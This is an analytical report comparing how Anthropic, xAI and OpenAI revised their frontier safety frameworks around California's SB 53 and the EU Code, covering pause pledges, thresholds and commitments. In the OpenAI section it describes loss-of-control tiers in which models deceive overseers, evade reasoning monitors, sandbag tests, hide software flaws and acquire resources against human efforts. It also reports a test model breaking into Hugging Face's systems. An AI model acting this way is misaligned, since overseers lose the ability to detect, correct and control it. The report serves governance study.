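| Situation | RSP 2.2 | RSP 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lacks the safeguards a new capability calls for | It restricts deployment and further training | It commits to delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| A model could replace an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case | No threshold at this level, though reports on risk may cover similar ground |
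| States might steal the weights of a model that dramatically speeds up AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Ambitious security research; Level 4 security as an industry recommendation |
| Anthropic justifies going ahead by pointing to competitors' risks | It acknowledges the overall risk and presses for regulation | It also publishes its reasoning, and the board and the Trust must approve the report if that reasoning plays a major role |

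The two scenarios for delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. In the first scenario, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, and it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, and it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor has weak safeguards, it is possible that neither scenario applies, in which case Anthropic can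 proceed without breaking the policy.

Anthropic introduced two kinds of document to replace what it had removed. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set public goals, which Anthropic says "are not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain whether the models' benefits justify it. They cover publicly deployed models and some that Anthropic uses only internally. Williams and Freund note that the contents of Risk Reports look broadly consistent with the risk summaries that SB 53 requires and the model reports under the EU's Code. To that extent, Anthropic is publishing material that the law would have required it to prepare for officials anyway. Publishing it does let outsiders read the company's reasons for deploying a model, which they otherwise couldn't.

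The rewrite also changed which risks the RSP covers. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and every reference to cyber operations, without explaining why. They suggest that the company may no longer expect these risks to cause catastrophic harm. This is plausible given a footnote in version 3.4, where Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves SB 53's definition of the term to "separate compliance frameworks". A cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage could meet SB 53's threshold and still fall far below the RSP's.

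In December, Anthropic had said the RSP might go beyond the law. After February, it did so for automated AI research, but the legal framework covered cyber, radiological and nuclear risks more broadly. With a single framework, Anthropic could not have dropped any threshold covering those risks without leaving a gap in its SB 53 compliance.

No later revision up to version 3.4 restored the pause pledge. In version 3.1, from 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but it did not commit to doing so. Version 3.2, from 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, from 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 changed the research threshold so that a model doesn't cross it if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be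 far slower without AI. Anthropic argued that the trend would probably continue in that case rather than accelerate. Version 3.4 also reduced the guaranteed readership of unredacted Risk Reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees.

### Anthropic's reasons and the criticism

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that risk depends on what all developers do. If one company paused to install safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to drop the pledge in advance.

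The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because, as Williams and Freund explain, declaring that it had would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. That conclusion could depend on judgement. In the RSP's version history, Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the model's sabotage risks. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold, along with the duty to write an affirmative case.

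Anthropic also argues that fixed lists of controls for future models are too rigid because nobody yet knows which safeguards those models will need. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Karnofsky also objected that the highest levels of security against states are not currently achievable.

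Critics objected first to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding, despite the exception in the footnote. They also warn that dropping it makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that competitors who modelled their policies on the RSP may weaken them without adding anything in return. They think the new reports offer limited protection because Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions or, under the later revision, if the Trust requests it.

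Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the rewrite more favourably than they had at first. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an openly limited promise to one that the company would break or escape through a footnote. They also point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at similar cost.

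Their case for candour is persuasive about what Anthropic was likely to do, but the threat of a pause could have been useful even if a pause was unlikely. They themselves observe that deploying a model in breach of the pledge would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulators, while a report that admits high risk and defends deployment will not provoke the same reaction. SB 53 could have made the threat more credible by penalising a breach of the pledge, but only if the pledge was in the legal framework.

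They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should press harder for laws that bind everyone. Anthropic moved in that direction in June 2026 by asking for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Under the proposal, developers would have to test their models and publish summaries of the results. Anthropic also wrote that Congress should not override state law unless federal rules were at least as strong as the proposal's strongest measures.

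That proposal identifies four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research. The RSP of July 2026 has no threshold for the cyber risk, and Anthropic's description of the FCF doesn't list automated research, so a reader needs both documents to find all four. Only the FCF is enforceable under SB 53.

### Whether SB 53 could have enforced the pledge

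Anthropic did not mention a pause when it described the FCF, and SB 53 does not require one. This suggests, but does not prove, that the pledge to pause was never in the FCF. If so, Anthropic could have broken the pledge between 1 January and 24 February 2026 without violating the FCF. The Attorney General could then have relied only on the ban on materially false or misleading statements, which also applies outside the FCF. That ban could apply if Anthropic claimed to have safeguards that did not exist. It is poorly suited to a broken promise, because breaking a promise does not show that the company was lying when it made it.

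If the FCF did contain the pledge, Anthropic would have remained bound by it after rewriting the RSP, until it amended the FCF too. If it had amended the FCF on the day RSP 3.0 took effect, it would have had to publish and justify the change by 26 March.

If Anthropic had instead named RSP 2.2 as its legal framework, the pause pledge would have been enforceable for less than eight weeks, and even then a court would have had to deal with the exception for competitors and an ASL-4 standard that did not yet exist. Anthropic could still have replaced the policy on 24 February. SB 53 would have required it to publish the new version and its reasons, but it published both voluntarily. Separating the documents therefore protected Anthropic from penalties for breaking the pledge while it lasted, but made little difference to its freedom to drop the pledge.

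In its December announcement, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition intensifies. In context, "these commitments" refers to transparency practices such as publishing a framework and system cards. Anthropic kept those practices in February and added Risk Reports. But it dropped its pause pledge, which some readers may have counted among the commitments, because of the competitive pressure mentioned in the announcement.

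Anthropic did so openly, with a public explanation and a changelog. It did this partly by choice and partly because the RSP requires it to publish changes before they take effect, a rule that version 3.4 relaxes to allow publication on the same day. SB 53 did not require this openness, because its duty to justify changes applies only to the legal framework. If a less forthcoming developer kept its strongest promises in a voluntary document, SB 53 would not require it to announce that it had withdrawn them.

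## December 2025 to June 2026: xAI renames its framework, then revises it

Anthropic wrote a second document for SB 53, whereas xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, renamed its existing one. The introduction to xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) (RMF), dated 20 August, presents the company's "approach to policies for handling significant risks" from developing, deploying and releasing models such as Grok. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) (FAIF) followed on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, with nearly the same sentence. Besides updating the title, xAI inserted "including catastrophic risks" after "significant risks" and changed "AI models" to "xAI's AI models". It also added a one-sentence paragraph stating that the framework complies with SB 53.

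Both documents then name the same two major categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. These categories date from xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) of 20 February. In December xAI added only a statement that these risks include catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and a footnote copying the statutory definition. The company had reason to expect that the law would cover it. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded SB 53's computing threshold.

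### How much of the August text xAI kept

The August RMF has about 120 sentences, counting list entries but not headings, footnotes or an outline of restricted laboratory work. About 114 of them, or 95 percent, appear in the December document unchanged except for the framework's name or minor punctuation. xAI made a substantive change to only one of the other six, the sentence on how much harm counts as catastrophic. It also added nine sentences and the footnote.

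xAI seems to have copied the text out of the August PDF. In the December description of BioLP-bench, a test in which a model must find the mistake in a biology protocol, one sentence breaks off for the title of a paper about a different benchmark and a stray "4". In August that sentence ran over a page break, with the title in a footnote at the bottom of one page and the number 4 on the next.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured the overlap another way, by tracing each commitment from one version of a company's framework to the next. A commitment here is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, threshold, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Of the 43 commitments in the August RMF, xAI weakened one, strengthened three and carried over 39 without material change. It also added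 five.

Language models helped with the first round of coding and carried out all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the texts independently of Zhu. The repeated runs agreed closely on which changes were material, which is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy. The December changes are few enough for a reader to check directly, and the December result fits the sentence count.

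### The two numbers

xAI kept two numerical criteria for deploying a system unchanged in the December text. For malicious use, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions from an internal set that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. For loss of control, the model's dishonesty rate must be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

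Both criteria measure how a model behaves, not what it could do for someone who got past its refusals, which is what a capability threshold is meant to measure. xAI named four public tests that come closer to this: the Virology Capabilities Test on practical laboratory skills, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge called WMDP, BioLP-bench, and Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. It set no limit on a model's score in any of them. In both documents, xAI said it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks.

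The limit on restricted questions is also less strict than it looks, because users can rephrase a question and try again. A model that answered 4 percent of restricted questions would pass. If each rephrasing had an independent 4 percent chance of success, a user who tried 20 times would have a 56 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.96²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so the actual chance could be higher or lower. xAI did not specify whether its test includes deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards.

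The MASK criterion drew the harsher criticism. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that the benchmark "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". This seems right, although a model that lies under pressure may be harder to supervise. Meeting a limit that allows a model to lie nearly half the time cannot show that the model will stay under its developer's control.

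When Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported that xAI had violated even this lenient policy soon after publishing it. One possible defence was that agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself, fell outside the policy's concern with loss of control. The LessWrong copy of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* answers that the criterion covered system deployment regardless of a model's capabilities or use.

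In December xAI repeated the MASK criterion word for word, though it could have limited it to chat models or dropped it. From 1 January, a similar release could have counted as a failure to comply with its own framework. Two other passages that xAI carried over would have helped it contest a penalty. In them, xAI said that it "may utilize" the document's thresholds and that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark.

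The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with quantitative thresholds but found that the company did not specify what mitigation would follow a breach. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, called the thresholds "effectively non-binding" for the same reason. Its reviewers gave xAI a D for its safety framework and an F overall.

### Safeguards promised and safeguards only possible

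The table lists some of the wording that appears in both the August and December documents, sorted by whether xAI described a practice or only something it "may" do.

| Subject | Stated as a practice | Only possible |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Training models to refuse; filters for biological and chemical weapons topics | Answering vetted users, or answering when the information is easy to find |
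| An imminent threat | Giving "risk owners" responsibility for mitigating identified risks | Notifying law enforcement, suspending accounts, shutting a system down |
| Outside experts | Working with them to find the steps where safeguards can stop an attacker | Giving outside testers or agencies unredacted documents |
| Publication | None | Benchmark results, the share of code that AI writes, staff surveys |
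| Model weights | Security sufficient against a motivated thief who is not a state | None |

xAI was firm about routine refusals, which its models already performed, and kept its options open on the steps that would cost it most, such as shutting a system down. The filters are the most specific safeguard. They watch conversations for a published list of topics, including ways around supply controls and methods for altering pathogens, and return a brief refusal when they detect one. For cyberattacks xAI relied on ordinary refusals alone, on the ground that independent assessments had found its models less capable than a human professional. The December text repeats that finding without naming or dating the assessments.

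xAI had weakened its wording on outside experts before any law required a framework. According to Zhu, the February draft committed xAI to having external red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test the safeguards, but the August wording no longer guaranteed an outside party. Two days after publishing the August RMF, xAI replaced the file with a version that kept the same date but omitted "AISI", an abbreviation that government AI safety institutes use, from the list of organisations that had helped choose the filter topics.

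### What xAI added for California

Most of the December additions correspond to a topic on SB 53's list, and most are one sentence long.

| SB 53 topic | What xAI added in December |
|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | References to the US standards agency NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Frontier Model Forum, with annual reviews |
| Capability thresholds and mitigations | No new threshold or safeguard |
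| Review before deployment | An assessment of benchmark results and of how well mitigations work |
| Third parties | Nothing |
| Updating the framework | Updates before major new capabilities and after incidents |
| Security of model weights | Encryption, role-based access and real-time monitoring |
| Critical safety incidents | Three ways of noticing them: internal testing, automated alerts and public comments on X |
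| Internal governance | Periodic audits by the risk owners |
| Internal use of models | A review of risks such as "oversight evasion" before extensive rollout |

The sentence on internal use is the most substantive addition because it specifies an action that must come before extensive rollout, but it doesn't name a finding that would stop the rollout. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report. xAI gave no criterion for this, although it declared that the document complies with the act.

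The one sentence that xAI rewrote became broader in one way and narrower in another. The August version focused on requests that posed a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. The December version instead used SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50 and counts serious injuries as well as deaths. But that definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a model that coached a human attacker step by step could fall within the August version's focus but outside the December version's. This probably matters little in practice, because xAI kept a broader sentence that applies heightened safeguards to any request with a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of a major cyberattack.

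Apart from a few additions, the December step was relabeling. On the five-part test, it changed one *threshold* (more exactly, the definition of the harm that xAI focuses on) and added one *triggered action*, the review before internal rollout. The *decision-maker* remained vague, since xAI still did not name the risk owners or say who could refuse a release. The *room for discretion* stayed as wide as before. Only the *legal consequence* changed substantially, because 39 commitments that had been voluntary in August were now part of a document that xAI presented as its SB 53 framework.

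### The June 2026 rewrite

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June, has the same title as the December document and a largely different text. By the same count as before, only about 30 of the 120 August sentences survive nearly word for word. Zhu traced 48 commitments from the December version and found that xAI had weakened or removed 24, strengthened 10 and left 14 without material change, while adding 10. The figure for weakening is somewhat inflated, because Zhu counts a commitment as weaker if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another.

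| Question | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted answers; dishonesty below 1 in 2 on MASK | "Acceptable" systemic risk, with a safety margin and no number |
| Triggered action | Criteria for deployment, with no stated response to a breach | xAI "will only proceed" if it determines that the risk is acceptable |
| Decision-maker | Risk owners, with no named person or body for releases | Risk owners for incidents, and again nobody named for releases |
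| Room for discretion | Benefits may outweigh a benchmark result | An overall judgement based on all the evidence |
| Legal consequence | xAI declares compliance with SB 53 | xAI cites the EU's Code of Practice and does not mention SB 53 |

xAI took the new structure from the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which it cites in footnotes for its terminology and for its four risk domains, now including harmful manipulation. It promised a full assessment and mitigation of systemic risk for its frontier models at least once a year. Each assessment combines research on the risk in general, tests of the model, modelling of how harm could come about, an estimate of its probability and severity, and monitoring after release. These steps are new, and a company that carried them out properly would know far more about its models than two test scores could tell it.

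The "will only proceed" clause partly addresses the Future of Life Institute's objection that nothing connected a breach to a decision about deployment. The clause covers development and use as well as release, and xAI deleted the passage that let benefits outweigh a benchmark result. But the revision also removed the names of all the benchmarks and the only numbers that could have been used to measure a breach. Under the December version, an outsider with access to MASK could have tested a released model and shown that it failed the criterion. To show a breach after June, they would have to show that xAI had not really judged a risk acceptable, or had judged it in bad faith.

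xAI refers to "risk tiers" in the June text without defining any. The Code requires measurable tiers, so xAI may have defined them in a fuller version that only the AI Office sees. California allows redactions too, but xAI did not indicate that it had made any.

Some safeguards became stronger:

- On cyberattacks, xAI now accepts that frontier models can give attackers "meaningful uplift", and it adds tests of agents, training against attempts to defeat refusals, filters and monitoring to its ordinary refusals.
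- On security, it promises a documented goal that covers insiders and state-sponsored thieves, which it will review every year.
- On dangerous requests, it dropped the exception for vetted users, although it may still offer some features only to trusted parties.

Other parts of the framework became weaker. xAI's heightened safeguards used to apply to any prompt that posed a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of mass harm. They now apply to prompts that "demonstrate intent" to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction, so a dangerous question from someone who hides their purpose may no longer trigger them. xAI no longer publishes its list of restricted biological and chemical topics or names the outside organisations that helped write it. It also removed the list of results it might publish and its whistleblower wording.

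In December, xAI said it "may" notify law enforcement of an imminent threat if it thought this was warranted. In June, it said it "will" send authorities an incident report by the required deadline whenever the law makes an incident reportable. This adds little, because the company would have to do so anyway. xAI still says it "may" suspend accounts or shut a system down.

xAI is still subject to SB 53 after dropping the reference to California. Its *Trust & Safety* page lists the Frontier AI Framework, and the company appears to have no other framework. The June text is harder to match to SB 53's list of requirements than the December text. It omits the term "catastrophic risk" and the review for oversight evasion before internal rollout, and xAI names no outside evaluator of its models' risks. The general promise to proceed with "the use of the model" only at acceptable risk might cover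 internal use, but only if a court interprets it that way.

### Timing and the missing explanation

xAI made its substantive revision in June 2026, six months after California's deadline. The December 2025 version, issued for SB 53, changed less than any other since February 2025, apart from a correction of about one word to the draft. Zhu found that xAI materially changed 27 of 42 existing commitments between February and August 2025, four of 43 in December, and 34 of 48 in June 2026. The June revision came 33 days before the Commission gained its power to enforce the EU duties on 2 August. That timing and the revision's borrowed vocabulary suggest that xAI rewrote the framework because of the EU rules, though xAI has not confirmed this.

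Zhu looked for changelogs, version histories, announcement posts and other statements from seven developers that had revised their frameworks, and xAI was the only one that had never published an explanation of a change. Before 2026, such explanations were voluntary. SB 53 now requires developers to justify a material modification within 30 days, which made 30 July the deadline for the June version. That version removed every numerical criterion in the framework, which seems material under any plausible definition. As of September, Zhu had found no justification.

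## January to May 2026: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its new legal framework compared

Anthropic and xAI each named a legal framework in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (FGF) followed on 28 May 2026, 147 days after the law took effect. Like Anthropic, OpenAI wrote a new document and kept its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework (PF). But it copied the most important definitions from the PF into the FGF, much as xAI had reused its August text.

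### Which document applied before 28 May

From 1 January 2026, SB 53 required OpenAI to have a published framework. OpenAI does not appear to have named any document as that framework before May, but the obvious candidate is version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025.

The best evidence comes from February, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the PF, and therefore SB 53, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the PF. In Nolan's account, OpenAI did not make the simpler argument that the PF was a voluntary policy with no standing under the law. This suggests that OpenAI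 treated the PF as its legal framework, but doesn't prove it, since a company might rather deny breaking a promise than call it unenforceable.

OpenAI also had a strong reason to rely on the PF. Without it, the company would apparently have had no published framework for almost five months, and failing to publish one is itself a violation. OpenAI therefore probably relied on the PF, though its known statements don't establish whether it did.

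OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) would have met SB 53's requirements imperfectly. It covers capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluation, security, governance and updates. For incidents, it provides only round-the-clock staff for security problems and a way for employees to report breaches of the policy. It has no process for identifying a critical safety incident as SB 53 defines one. Its thresholds are also based on much larger harms. OpenAI set them for "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts just above 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

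Which document applied also affects whether OpenAI had to justify its May change publicly. If the PF was its legal framework, replacing it with the FGF was probably a material modification, and OpenAI had until 27 June to publish a justification. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the FGF explains how its practices align with new legal requirements, but did not list the PF commitments it had left out or say why. If the PF was not its legal framework, OpenAI had no legal framework to modify, but it had missed the January deadline.

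### One text with two legal roles

The FGF is OpenAI's framework under California's SB 53. In the EU, it is the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework, which signatories to the Code of Practice must write. OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025, as CIO Dive noted when the FGF came out. The company should therefore have three documents: the PF, the FGF and a full, unpublished EU framework that the AI Office can read.

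A summary can leave out material that the Code requires in the full framework. The FGF, for example, has no high-level account of the safeguards for each risk tier. OpenAI may have given that account only to the AI Office. In California, however, the FGF is the whole framework, and OpenAI doesn't indicate that it has redacted anything. OpenAI may therefore have made more specific commitments to the EU than California's Attorney General can enforce.

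In the FGF, OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to mean both the EU's systemic risk and SB 53's catastrophic risk. Its own description of the harm mentions more than 50 deaths but omits serious injuries, which SB 53 also counts. This probably makes no legal difference, because OpenAI also adopts the statutory meaning.

OpenAI published the FGF about two months before the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU duties. As with xAI's June revision, the timing suggests that the EU deadline had more influence than California's, which had passed long before. The announcement cites both laws but gives no reason for the date.

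### Scope: external release and "some cases" of internal use

The FGF covers models that meet SB 53's computing threshold and models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk. The PF applies, regardless of computing power, to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards do not address. A small model that was unexpectedly good at cyberattacks would therefore fall under the PF but might not under the FGF.

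OpenAI applies the FGF's process for assessing and mitigating risk to covered models that it has released to outside users. It also applies the process "in some cases", which it doesn't specify, to models that it uses internally, but only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use in general, and gives the circumvention of oversight as one example.

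If an employee used an unreleased model to plan a biological attack, the case would fall outside the FGF's risk process because the model would not have circumvented any oversight. The FGF's security chapter does, however, include staff screening and monitoring for insider threats. The PF is broader here because it covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially advance what AI systems can do, and requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous models.

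Whatever the FGF covers, SB 53 requires OpenAI, as a large developer, to send California recurring assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. But SB 53 also has gaps. During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites reporting by Politico.

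### Thresholds carried over almost word for word

The PF has two capability thresholds for each risk it tracks. *High* means a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and *Critical* means it could open an unprecedented route to such harm. The FGF has three tiers. For biological and cyber risks, Tier 2 corresponds to High and Tier 3 to Critical.

| Risk | PF threshold and FGF tier | Wording found in both | What changed in the FGF |
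|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High, Tier 2 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Quotation marks around "novice" removed |
| Biological and chemical | Critical, Tier 3 | Help for an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Nothing |
| Cyber | High, Tier 2 | Removal of "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | The model must also give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" |
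| Cyber | Critical, Tier 3 | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", without human intervention | One "the" and one hyphen added |

A zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that its developer doesn't yet know about. The Tier 3 definitions also keep the PF's alternative conditions. A model qualifies in biology if it can carry out the full process of making a dangerous agent once OpenAI connects it to laboratory equipment, and in cyber if it can plan and execute a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal.

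The added words about small organizations could narrow the cyber threshold. Under the PF, it doesn't matter who benefits when a model removes a bottleneck. A model so expensive to run that only large, well-funded groups gained from it would still be High, but OpenAI could argue that it had not reached Tier 2. The examples beside the Tier 2 definition include technical novelty and consistent performance across an operation. Although they are only examples, they could also narrow the threshold by influencing how OpenAI applies the definition.

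The FGF's Tier 1 covers models below the High level. OpenAI had dropped the "low" and "medium" levels from the PF in 2025 because they did not affect its decisions in practice, so adding this bottom tier probably changes little.

OpenAI reused more than the tiers. Its list of people it consults about new risks is nearly the same in both documents, but the FGF adds the European Commission. Both documents treat the result of a capability test as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of a model, and both base the final decision about a threshold on a "holistic" judgement of the evidence.

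OpenAI developed its High and Critical thresholds from scenarios with thousands of victims, but in the FGF it applies the same definitions to incidents with just over 50. A model could therefore stay below Tier 2 and still pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53. For example, Tier 1 for weapons includes models that lower barriers for experts, and an expert might need only a little help to kill more than 50 people. SB 53 permits these thresholds because it lets companies set their own. However, OpenAI adopted the law's definition of harm without explaining why thresholds designed for a much larger harm still suit it.

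The FGF has a similar gap for nuclear and radiological weapons. It includes them in its category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, but its definitions of Tiers 2 and 3 mention only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI reused the PF's explanation almost unchanged: building a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge and scarce materials, and nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. In the PF, OpenAI listed these weapons as an area for further research and said it would heighten safeguards, in consultation with the US government, if a model could meaningfully help someone create such a threat. In the FGF, it promises further research and discussions with national security bodies, but not the heightened safeguards.

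### The new loss-of-control tiers

The main addition to the risk tables is a set of tiers for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Each tier is based on both how well a model works on its own and how well it can deceive the people overseeing it.

| Tier | Ability to work independently | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably, but below expert level | Deceives in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to |
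| 2 | Does long, complex work about as well as a human expert | Reliably escapes detection by various tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading human control |

The ideas behind these tiers were already in the PF, which listed several related abilities as "Research Categories", areas that OpenAI did not yet understand well enough to set formal thresholds. They included long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction), sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), undermining safeguards, and surviving and replicating independently. The FGF's examples include a Tier 1 model that may underperform when instructed to, a Tier 2 model that can hide flaws in software that experts then miss, and a Tier 3 model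 that can acquire resources while people try to stop it.

OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory and likely to change, except for risks related to AI self-improvement. This exception is hard to apply because none of the three definitions mentions self-improvement. OpenAI may have had the PF's thresholds for that risk in mind, but it did not copy them into the FGF. Under the PF, a model is High if, compared with 2024, it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it fully automates AI research. One sign of this would be a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace OpenAI could sustain for several months. A model that fully automated AI research without being able to deceive its overseers would be Critical under the PF but have no clear place in the FGF's tiers.

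A model that reached Tier 2 might also evade the tests meant to place it there. Under the PF, OpenAI would respond to such sandbagging by using a test method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. The FGF includes neither step. In it, OpenAI writes only that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, as it did in February for the cyber abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. This describes past practice and doesn't commit the company to doing the same for deception.

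The loss-of-control tiers define levels of capability, which the PF had not done for most of these abilities. But OpenAI attached no action to any tier. It has not yet defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, the other risk category that the FGF adds.

### What the PF specifies and the FGF leaves general

The largest differences concern what OpenAI does after a model reaches a threshold.

| Subject | PF version 2 | FGF |
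|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at High or Tier 2 | Security controls, plus protection against misuse before external release for biological and cyber risks | "Appropriate" measures for each model, tied to no tier |
| Internal use of a model with High cyber capability | Protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment | No specific requirement |
| Response at Critical or Tier 3 | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No requirement to halt |
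| Checking safeguards | For each route to harm, a safeguard, a way to measure it and a level it must reach | An assessment of effectiveness, with no set procedure |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own, under conditions | No clause |
| AI self-improvement | High and Critical thresholds | A cause of loss of control, with no threshold of its own |
| Model version for testing | One that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software | Not specified |
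| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" arrange it if it judges deeper tests necessary and they are feasible | OpenAI "may" seek it |

OpenAI kept the central deployment rule in a general form. Under the FGF, it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". It also documents why it considers the risk acceptable and what could invalidate that conclusion. But reaching Tier 2 no longer triggers any particular safeguard, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2 of the PF, promoted stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The FGF keeps the phrase but omits most of those requirements.

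The difference matters for Astra, a model that OpenAI assessed in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that the model had reached the PF's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The FGF defines Tier 3 in the same way, so Astra should belong there too. The PF requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the FGF allows OpenAI to approve continued development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

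The FGF omits the PF's clause on competitors, which can make it either stricter or looser than the PF. Under the PF, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also assess that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The FGF gives no such permission, but it also doesn't set fixed safeguards for any tier. OpenAI could therefore weaken its safeguards for competitive reasons without meeting the PF's conditions, as long as it still considered the risk acceptable.

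The PF is not very precise either. The safeguards against misuse and misaligned models in its appendix are explicitly only examples, and OpenAI decides whether the ones it chooses are enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the attention to misalignment during internal deployment but complained that the safeguard sections set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair for the safeguards, but the PF does specify which kinds of protection OpenAI needs at each threshold and when. The FGF omits most of this.

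Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticizes Anthropic's separate legal document, the FCF, for defining risk tiers without attaching binding mitigations to them. The tiers in OpenAI's FGF also largely lack binding mitigations, although the general rule against deploying a model with unacceptable risk still binds the company.

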